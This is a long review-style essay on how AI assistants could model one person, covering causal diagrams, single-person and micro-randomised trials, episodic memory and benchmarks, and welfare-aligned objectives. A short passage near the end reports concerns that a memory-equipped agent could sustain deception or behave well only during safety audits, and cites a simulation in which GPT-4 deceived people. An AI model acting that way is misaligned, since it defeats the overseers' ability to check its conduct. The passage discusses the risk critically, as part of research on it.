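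In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) proposes that systems keep an explicit model of a person's beliefs, goals and emotions, as a list of hypotheses with a confidence attached to each, and revise it after every interaction. In her example, a robot is checking in with an older man who hesitates and doesn't mention his medication. The robot considers three hypotheses: he believes he has already taken it, he has forgotten or is unsure, or he is avoiding the subject. It asks whether he has taken it and uses his reply to update all three, rather than recording him as someone who neglects his medicine.

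The man could inspect and dispute that list, and a carer could trace why the robot asked. But the list is only part of a causal structure. To choose between asking, waiting and calling a relative, the robot also needs to predict how he would react to each action under each hypothesis. Gena warns that such systems may read too much into behaviour, intrude on privacy and be too confident about what they infer. She does not test the framework empirically.

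An explicit diagram can inspire too much confidence. Kungurtsev, Moore and colleagues (2025) point out in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* that the usual methods for learning diagrams from data assume that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, which is rarely true. They found no paper in which a diagram learned from real data passed all of its own statistical tests. For claims about people, they want consistent evidence from statistics and from other fields, such as physiology and psychology. By that standard, a diagram learned only from the student's app records is a list of guesses, but it is still worth writing down because she and her tutor can then check each guess in turn.

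People can correct an assistant by editing its causal diagram of them only if the assistant uses that diagram to make decisions. Suppose a neural network decides when to lock a student's laptop, and a separate program draws a plausible diagram afterwards. If the student deletes the arrow from midnight to abandoned drafts, her laptop can still lock at midnight, because her edit doesn't change the network.

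## Learning what affects what in a single life

To check an arrow in a student's causal diagram, somebody has to find out what difference the cause makes to her. Take the arrow from reminders to finished work. On evening t, let Yₜ(1) be 1 if she would finish with a reminder and 0 if she wouldn't, and let Yₜ(0) be the same for that evening without a reminder. The reminder's effect on that evening is

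Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0).

She either gets the reminder or doesn't, so nobody ever observes both terms, however good the sensors are.

An assistant can estimate only an average, either over many of a person's own evenings or over many people. Averages over people are much easier to obtain, because a company with a million users can observe more evenings in one day than one person has in a lifetime. But the average user may respond differently from that person.

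### From many people to one

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that patterns found across people do not necessarily hold for any one person. He borrowed the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that a process is ergodic if its statistical properties, including the average level, stay the same over time and are identical for everybody. For such a process, a survey of many people on one day shows the same correlations as a long record of one person. Learning violates the first condition, since a student who gets better at calculus usually gets less frustrated by it, and lasting differences between people violate the second.

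Hamaker and Schuurman illustrate the danger with alcohol and anxiety. The numbers below are invented to fit their example, with anxiety on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Lighter evening | Heavier evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 drinks, anxiety 3 | 2 drinks, anxiety 1 |
| Ben | 2 drinks, anxiety 6 | 4 drinks, anxiety 4 |
| Cal | 4 drinks, anxiety 9 | 6 drinks, anxiety 7 |

Within each person, every extra drink goes with one point less anxiety, but across the three people on their lighter evenings, it goes with 1.5 points more. A researcher who surveyed a crowd on one evening would see only the pattern across people, and might wrongly expect Ann to be more anxious than usual on evenings when she drinks more.

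Reversals like this occur in real data. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans of more than 4,000 children who pressed a button when they saw an arrow but had to hold back at a stop signal. The researchers compared slower children with faster ones, and each child's slower responses with the same child's faster ones. In many brain networks, the two comparisons gave different, sometimes opposite, associations between speed and activity. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the comparison across children used the difference in activity between stopping and responding, while the comparison within each child used activity from trial to trial.

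Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, found that estimates varied two to four times as much within individuals as within groups. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism*, they also found that fear and avoidance correlated only positively across people, but that some individuals showed no correlation and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

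Molenaar concluded that researchers have to analyse such processes one person at a time, and he restated this position in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015). That may be too strict. Adolf and Fried argue in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that results can sometimes carry over without ergodicity. In the table above, for example, the process isn't ergodic because Ann, Ben and Cal have different averages, but somebody who had studied only Ben could still correctly forecast how Ann's anxiety changes with her drinking. A researcher who wants to apply a group's result to one person needs only the relevant effect to be similar in both.

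The average effect across a group often differs from the effect on one person. Hamaker and Schuurman describe schoolchildren who feel more in control after doing well. Some then work harder, while others relax and do less. A teacher who boosted every child's sense of control would help some and hinder the rest, and the average effect might be zero.

### Experimenting on one person

A single-patient trial is one way to avoid relying on data from other people. A doctor gives one patient a drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order, and compares the periods. Tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to send the student a reminder is the same kind of trial.

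The simplest analysis assumes that a reminder on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's outcome and that her response to reminders stays about the same throughout the trial. It also needs an outcome that appears quickly. The method suits reminders better than, say, advice to change her degree course, which she is unlikely to follow more than once or twice.

The number of evenings depends on the size of the effect. If she finishes with probability p₁ with a reminder and p₂ without one, the trial needs roughly

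n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

evenings of each kind. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The table applies this approach to the student from the reminder example, whose chance of finishing rises by ten points with a reminder, and to a student for whom reminders work much better.

| What the trial has to detect | Evenings needed in total |
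|---|---|
| An effect of 30 points (from 40 to 70 per cent) | about 80 |
| An effect of 10 points (from 55 to 65 per cent) | about 750 |
| The same 10 points, if the assistant knows each evening whether she is rested or strained | about 550 |
| A 10-point difference between the effects on rested and strained evenings | about 2,200 |

A good state estimate is useful in practice because it shortens the trial. But the last row shows that a system meant to learn how reminders work in each of her states would need six years of coin tosses. By then she would have left university, so the assumption that her response stays the same would almost certainly be false.

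### A trial with 44 walkers

A micro-randomised trial randomises many people, each of them repeatedly. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) describes trials that randomise each participant hundreds or thousands of times. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial of HeartSteps, a phone app and wristband that encourage people to walk. Five times a day for six weeks, the app would decide at random whether to send a suggestion, giving 210 decision points per person.

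By one calculation, 43 participants would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations if people were available for a suggestion half the time, and 33 would be enough if they were available 70 per cent of the time. The design needs so few people because it compares different moments in each person's life as well as comparing people with one another.

The app sends nothing to somebody who is driving or already walking, so the trial measures the effect of a suggestion only when people are available to receive one. Who is available can change during the study, since people who find the app annoying may keep silencing it. Klasnja and colleagues also warn about delayed effects. Somebody who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar may remember it and go the next day, when the app has sent nothing.

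The trial included 44 adults, and the researchers counted each person's steps in the 30 minutes after every decision. Over the six weeks, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253, or 14 per cent, a result just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). The effect started at 167 steps, or 66 per cent, and shrank as the study went on. Suggestions to go for a walk added 59 steps over the whole trial and 271 at the start. Suggestions to stand up and move around had no detectable effect.

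So the app could influence when people walked, but an assistant that had estimated the effect from the first few days would have overestimated it for much of the trial. In a later trial of text messages to university students, motivational messages added an estimated 717 steps (p = 0.083), and that effect also weakened with time.

All these figures are averages over participants. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (2025) describes micro-randomised trials as a way to estimate effects "at the individual level", and in principle they are. But a HeartSteps participant who was available half the time would have had about 105 usable decision points. By a simplified version of the calculation above, her data alone could reliably reveal only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.10 in one person would take a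 trial of more than three and a half years. Many decisions also come up less often. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which would provide only a little over 100 randomisations in four months.

### Borrowing from other people

Between studying one person and averaging over everybody, there is a compromise that statisticians call partial pooling. The assistant combines the student's own result with the average for other students:

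estimate = w × (her own effect) + (1 − w) × (average effect), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across students, and s is the standard error of her result. Suppose reminders add 5 points on average, with τ = 10, and the estimate from her own trial is 20 points. After 200 evenings s is about 7, so w is 0.67 and the combined estimate is 15 points. After only 20 evenings s is about 22, so w is 0.17 and the combined estimate is 7.5 points. The assistant can start with other students' results and rely more on her own records as they accumulate.

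Pooling requires estimates of the average effect and its spread across people, which have to come from other people's trials. Fifty students with 200 evenings each would give the average effect with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The method also assumes that the student resembles those fifty, and that people's effects cluster around the average. If reminders raise the outcome by 15 points for half of all students and lower it by 15 points for the other half, the average effect is zero, and pooling moves every student's estimate towards zero even though no student's effect is zero.

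Another approach looks for effects that stay constant from person to person even when people's usual behaviour differs. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* tries this with HeartSteps data, treating each user as a separate environment. It uses 27 of the 37 participants in its dataset and leaves out those who never interacted with the app, so effects that hold across those 27 may not hold for people who ignore such apps.

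Missing records are a wider problem for these trials, as Zhang, Dziak and colleagues discuss in *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025). A student may well skip the assistant's questions on the evenings when she is most strained. Detailed modelling can also require a lot of data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) models how a person's condition at one time affects their condition at the next. It uses data from HeartSteps II, a successor trial that gave 96 adults randomised prompts for a year, but draws on only ten of them, chosen because they had less than 40 per cent of key measures missing and varied enough within a day.

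### Does timing change effects tenfold?

Biswas and colleagues claim that the effects of well-timed and badly timed interventions differ by a factor of ten or more. If so, learning about one person would be much easier. Suppose reminders added 30 points at good moments and 3 at bad ones, and the assistant could tell the moments apart. It could detect that difference in a single student within about 430 evenings, whereas detecting a difference of ten points would take 2,200.

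The support for the claim is thin. Biswas and colleagues cite two articles for it, one about just-in-time interventions in general and the other about whether theories of health behaviour are adequate for mobile interventions. Their own illustrative chart of the timing effect shows a difference of only "several times".

HeartSteps doesn't support a tenfold difference either. Its largest reported contrast over time is almost fivefold, between 167 extra steps at the start and 35 on average. But this contrast concerns how long people had been using the app, not their state when a message arrived. Content also mattered, since people responded to suggestions to walk but not detectably to suggestions to move around. This is some evidence against the prediction that timing matters more than content, though the trial wasn't designed to compare the two.

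A ratio is also a poor way to measure the benefit of timing. If a well-timed message adds 60 steps and a badly timed one adds 6, the ratio is 10. If the badly timed message adds only 1, the ratio rises to 60, although the gain from good timing has barely changed. The difference in steps would be more informative.

The review *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Weight Management Among Adults With Excess Body Weight* (2025) describes the efficacy of the interventions' individual components as ambiguous. Oba, Moriishi and colleagues (2025) write in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults* that earlier studies had not sufficiently established whether prompts tailored to people's momentary states work.

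The newest micro-randomised trials have published plans but no results. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (2026) describes a trial that will choose among three wordings at every mealtime, record whether the person logs a meal within two hours, and check whether the reminders lose their effect. The trial should show how much wording matters, but every reminder comes at a scheduled mealtime, so it won't test other times. A 12-week trial for people with chronic pain could come closer to testing timing. Its plan, *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), notes that researchers can randomise when support arrives as well as its wording.

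### Growing a causal graph from text

Biswas and colleagues have tried another way to find causes in one person's life, which requires no coin tosses. Their system stores events such as diary entries, laboratory results and sensor readings as points in a graph. It converts the text of each event into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

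similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. When two unconnected events have similar embeddings, the system evaluates whether one caused the other and draws an arrow if it finds that one did.

In *Correlation Is Not Enough*, Biswas and colleagues found that existing embeddings were unsuitable for this. They tested three language models trained on biomedical text. Pairs from different fields that they considered unrelated had average similarities of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.92 (the target was below 0.35). A cortisol reading and stock-market volatility scored 0.83 with the three models combined. Related pairs within a field scored only slightly higher than unrelated ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups well.

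They then retrained the models on 72,034 examples, each with a text, a related text and an unrelated one. For one model, they added about 3,500 examples from a medical knowledge graph, a database in which experts have recorded links between concepts. Texts from the same field were initially 1.05 times as similar, on average, as texts from different fields. The ratio rose to 1.63 after the first round and 2.30 after the second. With the best threshold, the model's score for telling linked pairs from unlinked ones (F1, which penalises both missed links and false ones) rose from 72.7 to 93.0 per cent.

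The retraining clearly improved the embeddings as a measure of whether two texts are about related things, but it's much less clear that it made them evidence of causation. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish bad sleep raising cortisol from cortisol disturbing sleep. Many of the training pairs, such as questions with matching answers and concepts with their subtypes, are also related without either one causing the other.

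More importantly, the similarity of two texts doesn't depend on whose life they come from. If two students write "slept four hours" and "couldn't face the essay", both pairs get the same score, even if lack of sleep made one student unable to face the essay and dread of the essay kept the other awake. The system is supposed to find such individual differences. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people one at a time and found that the relationship between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person, but the similarity between the embeddings of "mood" and "cortisol" would be the same for all 30.

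The separation ratio is also a questionable target. The most useful links for this system connect different fields, for instance a diary entry about sleep to a hormone level in a blood test. A model that pushed apart every pair of items from different fields would improve the ratio but lose those links.

Comparing events by similarity takes little compute, so it could still help to choose which links to investigate. But a thousand events make 499,500 pairs. Suppose 1,000 of these are real causal links, and the filter catches 93 per cent of them while wrongly passing 7 per cent of the rest. It would pass 930 real links and almost 35,000 false ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of its suggestions would be right. A later step would have to pick out the real links from these suggestions, and the experiment doesn't test that step. The results don't support Biswas and colleagues' conclusion that, for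 one person, getting from correlation to causation is largely a matter of arranging embeddings well.

Biswas and colleagues treat two concepts in the medical graph as unrelated if no link or short chain connects them, on the grounds that a missing link amounts to an expert's statement that none exists. But a link can also be missing because nobody has studied the relationship, because it falls outside the graph's subject, or because it runs through several steps.

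One of their unrelated pairs is depression and BRCA1, a gene in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Even if the gene has no biological effect on mood, a woman may become depressed after learning that she has a dangerous variant. A fall in the stock market could similarly raise the cortisol of somebody whose savings are in shares. Biswas and colleagues themselves list personal finance and mood among the connections such a system should be able to make. A general medical graph contains little about these links because they depend on a particular person's circumstances.

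### Similar forecasts, different structure

Peng and Bui (2026), in *Similar Predictive Fit but Different Latent Dynamics*, give a reason to be cautious about checking an assistant's causal graph by whether it leads to good forecasts. They studied electrical recordings of brain activity from 99 people with epilepsy and 99 without. They divided each recording into 30-second segments and sorted the segments into four types, which served as states. For each person, they fitted a separate model that predicted the next state from the earlier ones and dropped any dependency that didn't help enough.

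The models predicted new segments equally well in both groups. Their average log-likelihood was −0.992 for people with epilepsy and −0.991 for the others, which corresponds to giving the correct next state a probability of about 0.37, compared with 0.25 for guessing. But the models for people with epilepsy kept an average of 10.01 of the 16 possible dependencies, compared with 5.67 for the others. When Peng and Bui used six states instead of four, the models for people with epilepsy still kept more, with an average of 19.90 of the 36 possible dependencies compared with 13.46.

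Part of the gap comes from models that kept no dependencies, 29 among the people without epilepsy and 8 among those with it. With four states, leaving these models out reduces the gap from 4.3 dependencies to about 2.9. How strongly a model penalises dependencies also affects how many it keeps, and Peng and Bui chose the strength of this penalty separately for each person. They note that nobody has yet checked whether a second recording of the same person would give a similar structure.

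The study shows that a forecast score can fail to reveal large differences in what personalised models have learned. Because it compares different people, it doesn't show that two conflicting models can fit the same person equally well. Peng and Bui call the dependencies predictive rather than causal because they observed the brain activity without changing it.

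## Episodic memory and what it adds to a current state

An assistant learns about the student from things that happen to her. Biswas and colleagues include "episodic temporal memory" in their list of requirements, so the assistant must remember an event even after drawing conclusions from it.

### What counts as an episode

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which is memory of particular events a person took part in, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) uses Paris as an example. Remembering a trip there uses episodic memory, while remembering that it is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Facts about oneself can be semantic too, as when people know where they were born without remembering the birth.

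Tulving also described remembering an event as a kind of "mental time travel" with an "experiential flavor". Probably no software has episodic memory in that sense. Other researchers define episodic memory as memory that combines what happened, where and when, which an observer can test. Scrub jays, for example, behave as if they remember which food they hid, where they hid it and when. Biswas's requirement is best read using this second definition, because an assistant can record an event with its time and circumstances whether or not it experiences anything.

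| What the assistant holds | Example |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | She usually rewrites after a harsh comment |
| Chat log | "Got the essay back", sent on 3 March at 21:14 |
| Episode | On the evening of 3 March, after four hours' sleep, she got a harsh comment on her history essay and rewrote for two hours |
| State estimate | The probability that she is rested today is 0.41 |

An assistant can build an episodic memory from a chat log, but the log alone is not quite one. It records when each message was sent, not when the events described in it happened. If the student mentions in April that she quarrelled with her examiner in March, the quarrel appears under April. The log also doesn't show how the assistant interpreted a message or what it concluded.

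### The redundancy objection

The best objection to the requirement follows from the strict definition of a state. If the state makes the rest of the past irrelevant, the assistant can discard each message once it has updated its estimate, and a complete record of the student's life wouldn't improve its forecasts.

The looser definition that Biswas and colleagues use avoids the objection, but a designer could simply add to the state whatever it omits.

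In the running example, the assistant put the probability that the student was rested at 0.68, then lowered it to 0.41 after a curt reply. The problem arises when the assistant learns that her brother had borrowed her phone and written the reply. The reply was not evidence about her, so the estimate should return to 0.68.

The assistant can't determine this from the number 0.41. It may have based that estimate on the reply, or it may have ignored the reply and used a sleep record, in which case the estimate should stay the same. To decide whether to change the estimate, the assistant needs a record of the reply and of how it used the reply.

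The correction becomes harder with time. Suppose the student herself sends a curt reply the next day, which lowers the estimate to 0.30, and the assistant only then learns about her brother. If it returns to 0.68 and works forward without the brother's message, it gets 0.41. A curt reply divides the odds that she is rested by three, but multiplying today's odds by three to undo the brother's message would give 0.57. This is too high because his message had already lost part of its influence overnight. The assistant therefore needs the later messages as well.

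An assistant needn't store episodes separately from its current state, because a complete state would include them. But a state makes the past irrelevant only if it is enough to interpret every future message, including "my brother wrote that". To interpret that message, the state has to contain the episode it refers to in some form.

A system that models a person may not need to keep her messages for long, because the past week's messages are nearly enough to estimate her present state. It needs to keep them longer if it has drawn lasting conclusions from them, such as that she dislikes being contacted in the evening.

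In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. *Why might animals remember?* discusses the similar proposal that episodic memory lets people represent and communicate the reasons for their beliefs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied Doyle's idea to the memory of language-model assistants. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their system marks the old address as superseded and flags the restaurant suggestions that depended on it, but deletes nothing. It correctly answered 99 per cent of 300 questions about 100 small sets of memories, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative. A system that rewrote its memories in place correctly answered only 42 per cent of the questions about the past, because it had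 erased the information needed to answer them.

However, Wang and colleagues gave their system the links between memories, and finding those links is the hard part in practice. Most of the gain came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without the step that passes changes on to dependent memories, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

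Besides old records, a system sometimes needs to keep links that show which record replaced which. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a user gives a client's budget as $30,000, changes it to $50,000, and then retracts the second figure as an error. To restore the first figure, the assistant needs a record that the second one replaced it.

### Replaying an evening and relearning the model

Episodes also allow an assistant to work out how a past occasion might have gone differently. Suppose the student got no reminder one evening and didn't finish her work, and that reminders never put her off working. If she was strained that evening, the chance that a reminder would have led her to finish is the 14 per cent from the earlier example. If she was rested, the same calculation gives 10/20, or 50 per cent. Her state today doesn't show which figure applies to that evening.

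The assistant was never certain of her state, so it has to combine the two cases. If its estimate that evening was 0.41, the chance that a reminder would have helped is about 20 per cent. If the estimate should have been 0.68 because her brother wrote the curt reply, the chance is about 28 per cent. Correcting one episode can therefore change how the assistant judges its own past decision.

This is a reason to keep episodes only if someone wants to assess a particular evening. To choose tonight's reminder, the assistant needs only the average effects and an estimate of her current state.

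A more general reason to keep individual episodes is that the system may later need to learn a different kind of model. Nagy and Orban (2017), in *Episodic memory for continual model learning*, point out that a summary that is adequate for one model is usually inadequate for a different kind. Suppose the assistant has recorded only that the student rewrote 10 of 20 essays after harsh comments, and it then begins to suspect that her reaction depends on the examiner. She may have rewritten all 10 essays marked by one examiner and none of the 10 marked by another, or the examiner may have made no difference. The total is the same in both cases, so the assistant can distinguish them only by looking at the individual essays.

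Nagy and Orban tested this with a program that estimated how many groups a series of 12 data points came from. One version kept only the statistics for its current best model. It tended to get stuck on that model because each point that didn't fit was too weak to justify a change on its own, and the program then discarded it. Another version could also store the one or two points that had changed its beliefs the most. When the data came from three groups, this roughly doubled the chance of correctly moving from a two-group model to a three-group one. An assistant may therefore need to keep only the surprising episodes. However, the experiment was very simple, and a model of a student can be wrong in many more ways.

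Repeated rewriting also damages summaries written by language models. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model write general lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. In other tasks, keeping the original episodes worked about as well as the summarising methods. The study used puzzles and simulated errands rather than facts about people, but an assistant that keeps rewriting its description of the student could go wrong in the same way.

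Old episodes don't help with relearning if they lack the relevant detail, such as the examiner's name, or if the student has changed so much that the episodes no longer describe her. They also don't help if the past has no bearing on the future. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) tested a program that predicts changes in its surroundings. When past and future changes were independent, its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent however much history it had.

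### Amnesia and forgetful friends

People with amnesia show that someone can lack episodic memories and still be as much an individual as anybody else. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left a man known as K.C. unable to recall any event from his own life. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he kept most of his earlier knowledge of facts, including facts about himself, and was polite, friendly and rather reserved. His family could have described him in detail.

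Biswas's requirement still holds in this case because it applies to the model, not the person. An assistant for K.C. might even need better records than one for the student, because if it misread something he did last Tuesday, he would not remember the event and so could not correct the mistake.

*Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old with amnesia who could not recall a single thing he had ever done. When psychologists asked him on two occasions which personality traits described him, his answers were consistent and agreed with how others saw him, including the daughter he lived with. He had an accurate model of at least one person, himself, without being able to recall any episodes from his life.

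D.B. might have formed that model while his memory still worked. K.C. is better evidence because his personality changed after his accident, from thrill-seeking and extroverted to reserved. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports that he could still largely update his knowledge of his own traits. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who had also lost much of her ability to learn facts, could not. This suggests that keeping a description of someone's traits up to date depends more on semantic than on episodic memory, although episodes may play some part, according to the paper.

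By contrast, *Eliminating episodic memory?* recounts Tulving's 1985 report that K.C. couldn't imagine possible future events any more than he could remember past ones. Predicting how a particular evening might unfold may therefore draw on episodic memory in a way that describing someone's character does not. But the damage to K.C.'s brain was widespread, and a computer doesn't have to make predictions the way a brain does.

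A friend who knows you well may be sure that you would hate a surprise party without remembering any occasion from which she learned this. By Minsky's definition, she has a model of you because she can use what she knows to answer questions about you.

Forgetting an event matters when someone has to correct a conclusion they drew from it. Suppose a friend thinks you are touchy, mainly because of one dinner, and then learns that you had a migraine that night. If she remembers the dinner and what she concluded from it, she can change her mind, even if she has forgotten the date. If she has only a general impression left, she can't tell how much of it to give up.

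A model therefore needs episodic memory if it has to take back particular inferences, judge past occasions or relearn from old evidence. Some models can describe or predict a person well without it, and the requirement doesn't imply anything about what makes someone the person they are.

### What the tests of memory measure

The best-known test of assistants' memory, *LongMemEval* (2024), has 500 questions about long conversation histories. It covers five abilities: finding a piece of information, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing updated facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In 2024, commercial systems got between 30 and 70 per cent right on an easier version. In August 2026, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reported 95.6 per cent and called the benchmark near-saturated. In October, *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95 per cent with a fairly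 small model that ran locally.

Not every memory system tracks a changing state well. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best one scored 58.0 per cent with one inexpensive model and 65.6 per cent with another. The second model scored slightly higher, 66.6 per cent, when it read the whole history instead of using a memory system.

A high score shows that an assistant can find and combine what a user told it, but not that it can withdraw a conclusion whose evidence has failed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that the updates in LongMemEval are also explicit. Their own test, *STALE*, covers less obvious changes. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day, mentions months later that he has broken his leg, then asks for help planning his commute. The best system they evaluated, using models from the first half of 2026, answered 55.2 per cent of 1,200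 such questions correctly. As in HorizonBench, systems often failed even though the evidence was in the record.

Questions about how something changed over time seem to be especially hard. *MemTrace* (2026) tested systems as the history grew. Given the full history, Gemini 3 Flash initially scored 66.0 per cent on questions about the present and 31.5 per cent on questions about how something had changed. By the end, these scores had fallen to 39.7 and 11.0 per cent.

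Good recall may also be less useful for predicting a person than a good general description. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) split the autobiographies of 14 historical people in half. A program turned the first half of each into a "behavioral specification", a document of about 5,000 words on how the person tends to reason and react. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then used it to predict how the person would respond to situations from the second half. Other language models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the person's own account.

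For the nine people the model initially knew least about, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 points. The full text of the first half raised it by 0.91 points but was about 25 times as long on average. Gulaya also added the specification to Mem0, Letta, Supermemory and Zep, which are commercial memory products. It improved the average score for three of the four in at least one set-up. It helped most with questions that required interpretation, and sometimes made answers worse when the product had already found the relevant fact.

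These results fit the example of the forgetful friend, because general patterns helped a good deal without a record of episodes. But the scale gives 1 point to a refusal and 2 to a wrong prediction, so a document can raise the score merely by encouraging the model to make a prediction. In one comparison, 41.2 per cent of answers contained a refusal or hedge when the model had no information, compared with 0.4 per cent when it had both a list of facts and the specification. As a check, Gulaya gave the model the specifications of other people picked at random. These raised scores by 0.15 points, compared with 0.35 for the correct ones, so perhaps two-fifths of the benefit had nothing to do with the particular person.

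Autobiographies may also make people look more consistent than they are, since one author chooses and explains all the events in retrospect. Gulaya develops the software that writes the specifications. The study didn't test whether a specification could be corrected after some of its evidence proved wrong.

An assistant can avoid some corrections by not drawing conclusions too early. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a fantasy fan who rates a fantasy drawing guide 3 out of 5. The reader may be losing interest in fantasy or may just dislike drawing guides. The system keeps both interpretations in a "buffer", with the evidence for each, until later ratings favour one of them. Only then should it change the profile that another program uses to make predictions. A "rulebook" records how much evidence this user's behaviour seems to require.

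On book ratings, the system's predictions were off by an average of 0.580 stars, compared with 0.594 for the best alternative with a profile of the same length. A version trained without the buffer was off by 0.590. The buffer mattered more just after an ambiguous event, such as a low rating for a genre the user normally liked. There, removing it raised the error from 0.687 to 0.719. Reading the user's full history gave a slightly lower overall error of 0.571. Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these small differences may be luck.

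Often, the later evidence never came. On the book task, 78.5 per cent of the interpretations in the buffer remained there at the end, and the system moved only 21 of 942 directly into the profile. More often, it cited them as evidence when it made some other change. The buffer therefore worked more like a small store of episodes with possible readings attached than a place to hold interpretations until they were confirmed. For the student, such a store could hold the curt reply with the notes "strained" and "someone else may have written this".

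### The risks of remembering more

A detailed record of someone's life is also dangerous, and DeChant argues that researchers should study the risks before such memories become common. The most obvious risk for a model of a person is that the assistant stores things she would rather it forgot. Another member of her household, a company or a government could then obtain them.

DeChant's other concerns apply to AI agents in general. An agent that remembers what it has done and what it has told people can sustain a more elaborate deception. It might learn when safety audits take place and behave well only then. It might also draw the wrong lesson from an episode. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour but misses that the owner asked permission, and later walks into the neighbour's flat to fetch some.

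The evidence for these risks is still thin. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad for one task is very different from a memory of many months. DeChant also expects benefits, since people could use an agent's memories to monitor it and explain what it did.

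He proposes four safeguards:

- People should be able to understand the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Developers should store memories in a form that users can separate from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories after it has formed them.

The last safeguard rules out assistants that keep rewriting their own records, a practice that did badly in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Separating the memories is difficult because an assistant also uses episodes to learn general facts, such as how often the student is curt when she is rested, and those facts remain after the episodes are removed.

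Deletion has a similar problem. If the student deletes the curt reply but the assistant keeps its estimate of 0.41, the estimate still reflects the reply, and the assistant can no longer work out how to correct it. The assistant should withdraw whatever it inferred from the reply before deleting the record. The same applies to guesses it has not yet acted on, and Kim and colleagues recommend that the rules on access and deletion cover their buffer as well as the profile.

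## Whether a model of a person must aim at that person's welfare

A state estimate, a causal diagram and a record of episodes all contain information about the student. The remaining requirement on Biswas and colleagues' list is that the system use this information for an objective aligned with her welfare, which they contrast with engagement. A company could also pursue several aims between these two, and people easily mistake one for another.

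### Five possible targets

If the student shows the assistant a weak draft at one in the morning and asks for comments, the best reply depends on what the designers want the assistant to maximise.

| Target | How a company could measure it | What it might favour that night |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement: her use of the product | Minutes, clicks, return visits | A long, lively conversation |
| Approval: her reaction to one answer | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Praise for the draft |
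| Stated preference: what she says she wants when somebody asks | A survey or a setting | Blunt criticism, because she chose that setting in September |
| Considered preference: what she would want after calm reflection with the relevant facts | An interview in the daytime about how earlier nights went | Blunt criticism, but tomorrow morning |
| Welfare: how well her life goes for her | Depends on the theory of welfare | Perhaps sleep |

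A clear explanation of a mistake could serve all five. But companies often choose engagement because it is the easiest to measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* gives the example of Twitter (now X), where about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred. The platform sells advertising, so it wants to keep people entertained. That goal is too general to determine which posts to show each person, but the platform can choose posts by predicting what each person will click on.

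Biswas and colleagues count even users' self-reported mood as a sign of engagement. They treat progress towards long-term goals, a stable course over time and gains that depend on the system's support as signs of welfare.

### What a system would have to measure

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. An assistant that followed this view would need to find out how the student feels, for instance by asking her at random times of day. It could also try to read her face, but Yin and colleagues note that people mask their emotions, sometimes without meaning to. Hedonism also has the awkward implication that false praise for her weak draft is good for her if it makes her happy and never causes her trouble later.

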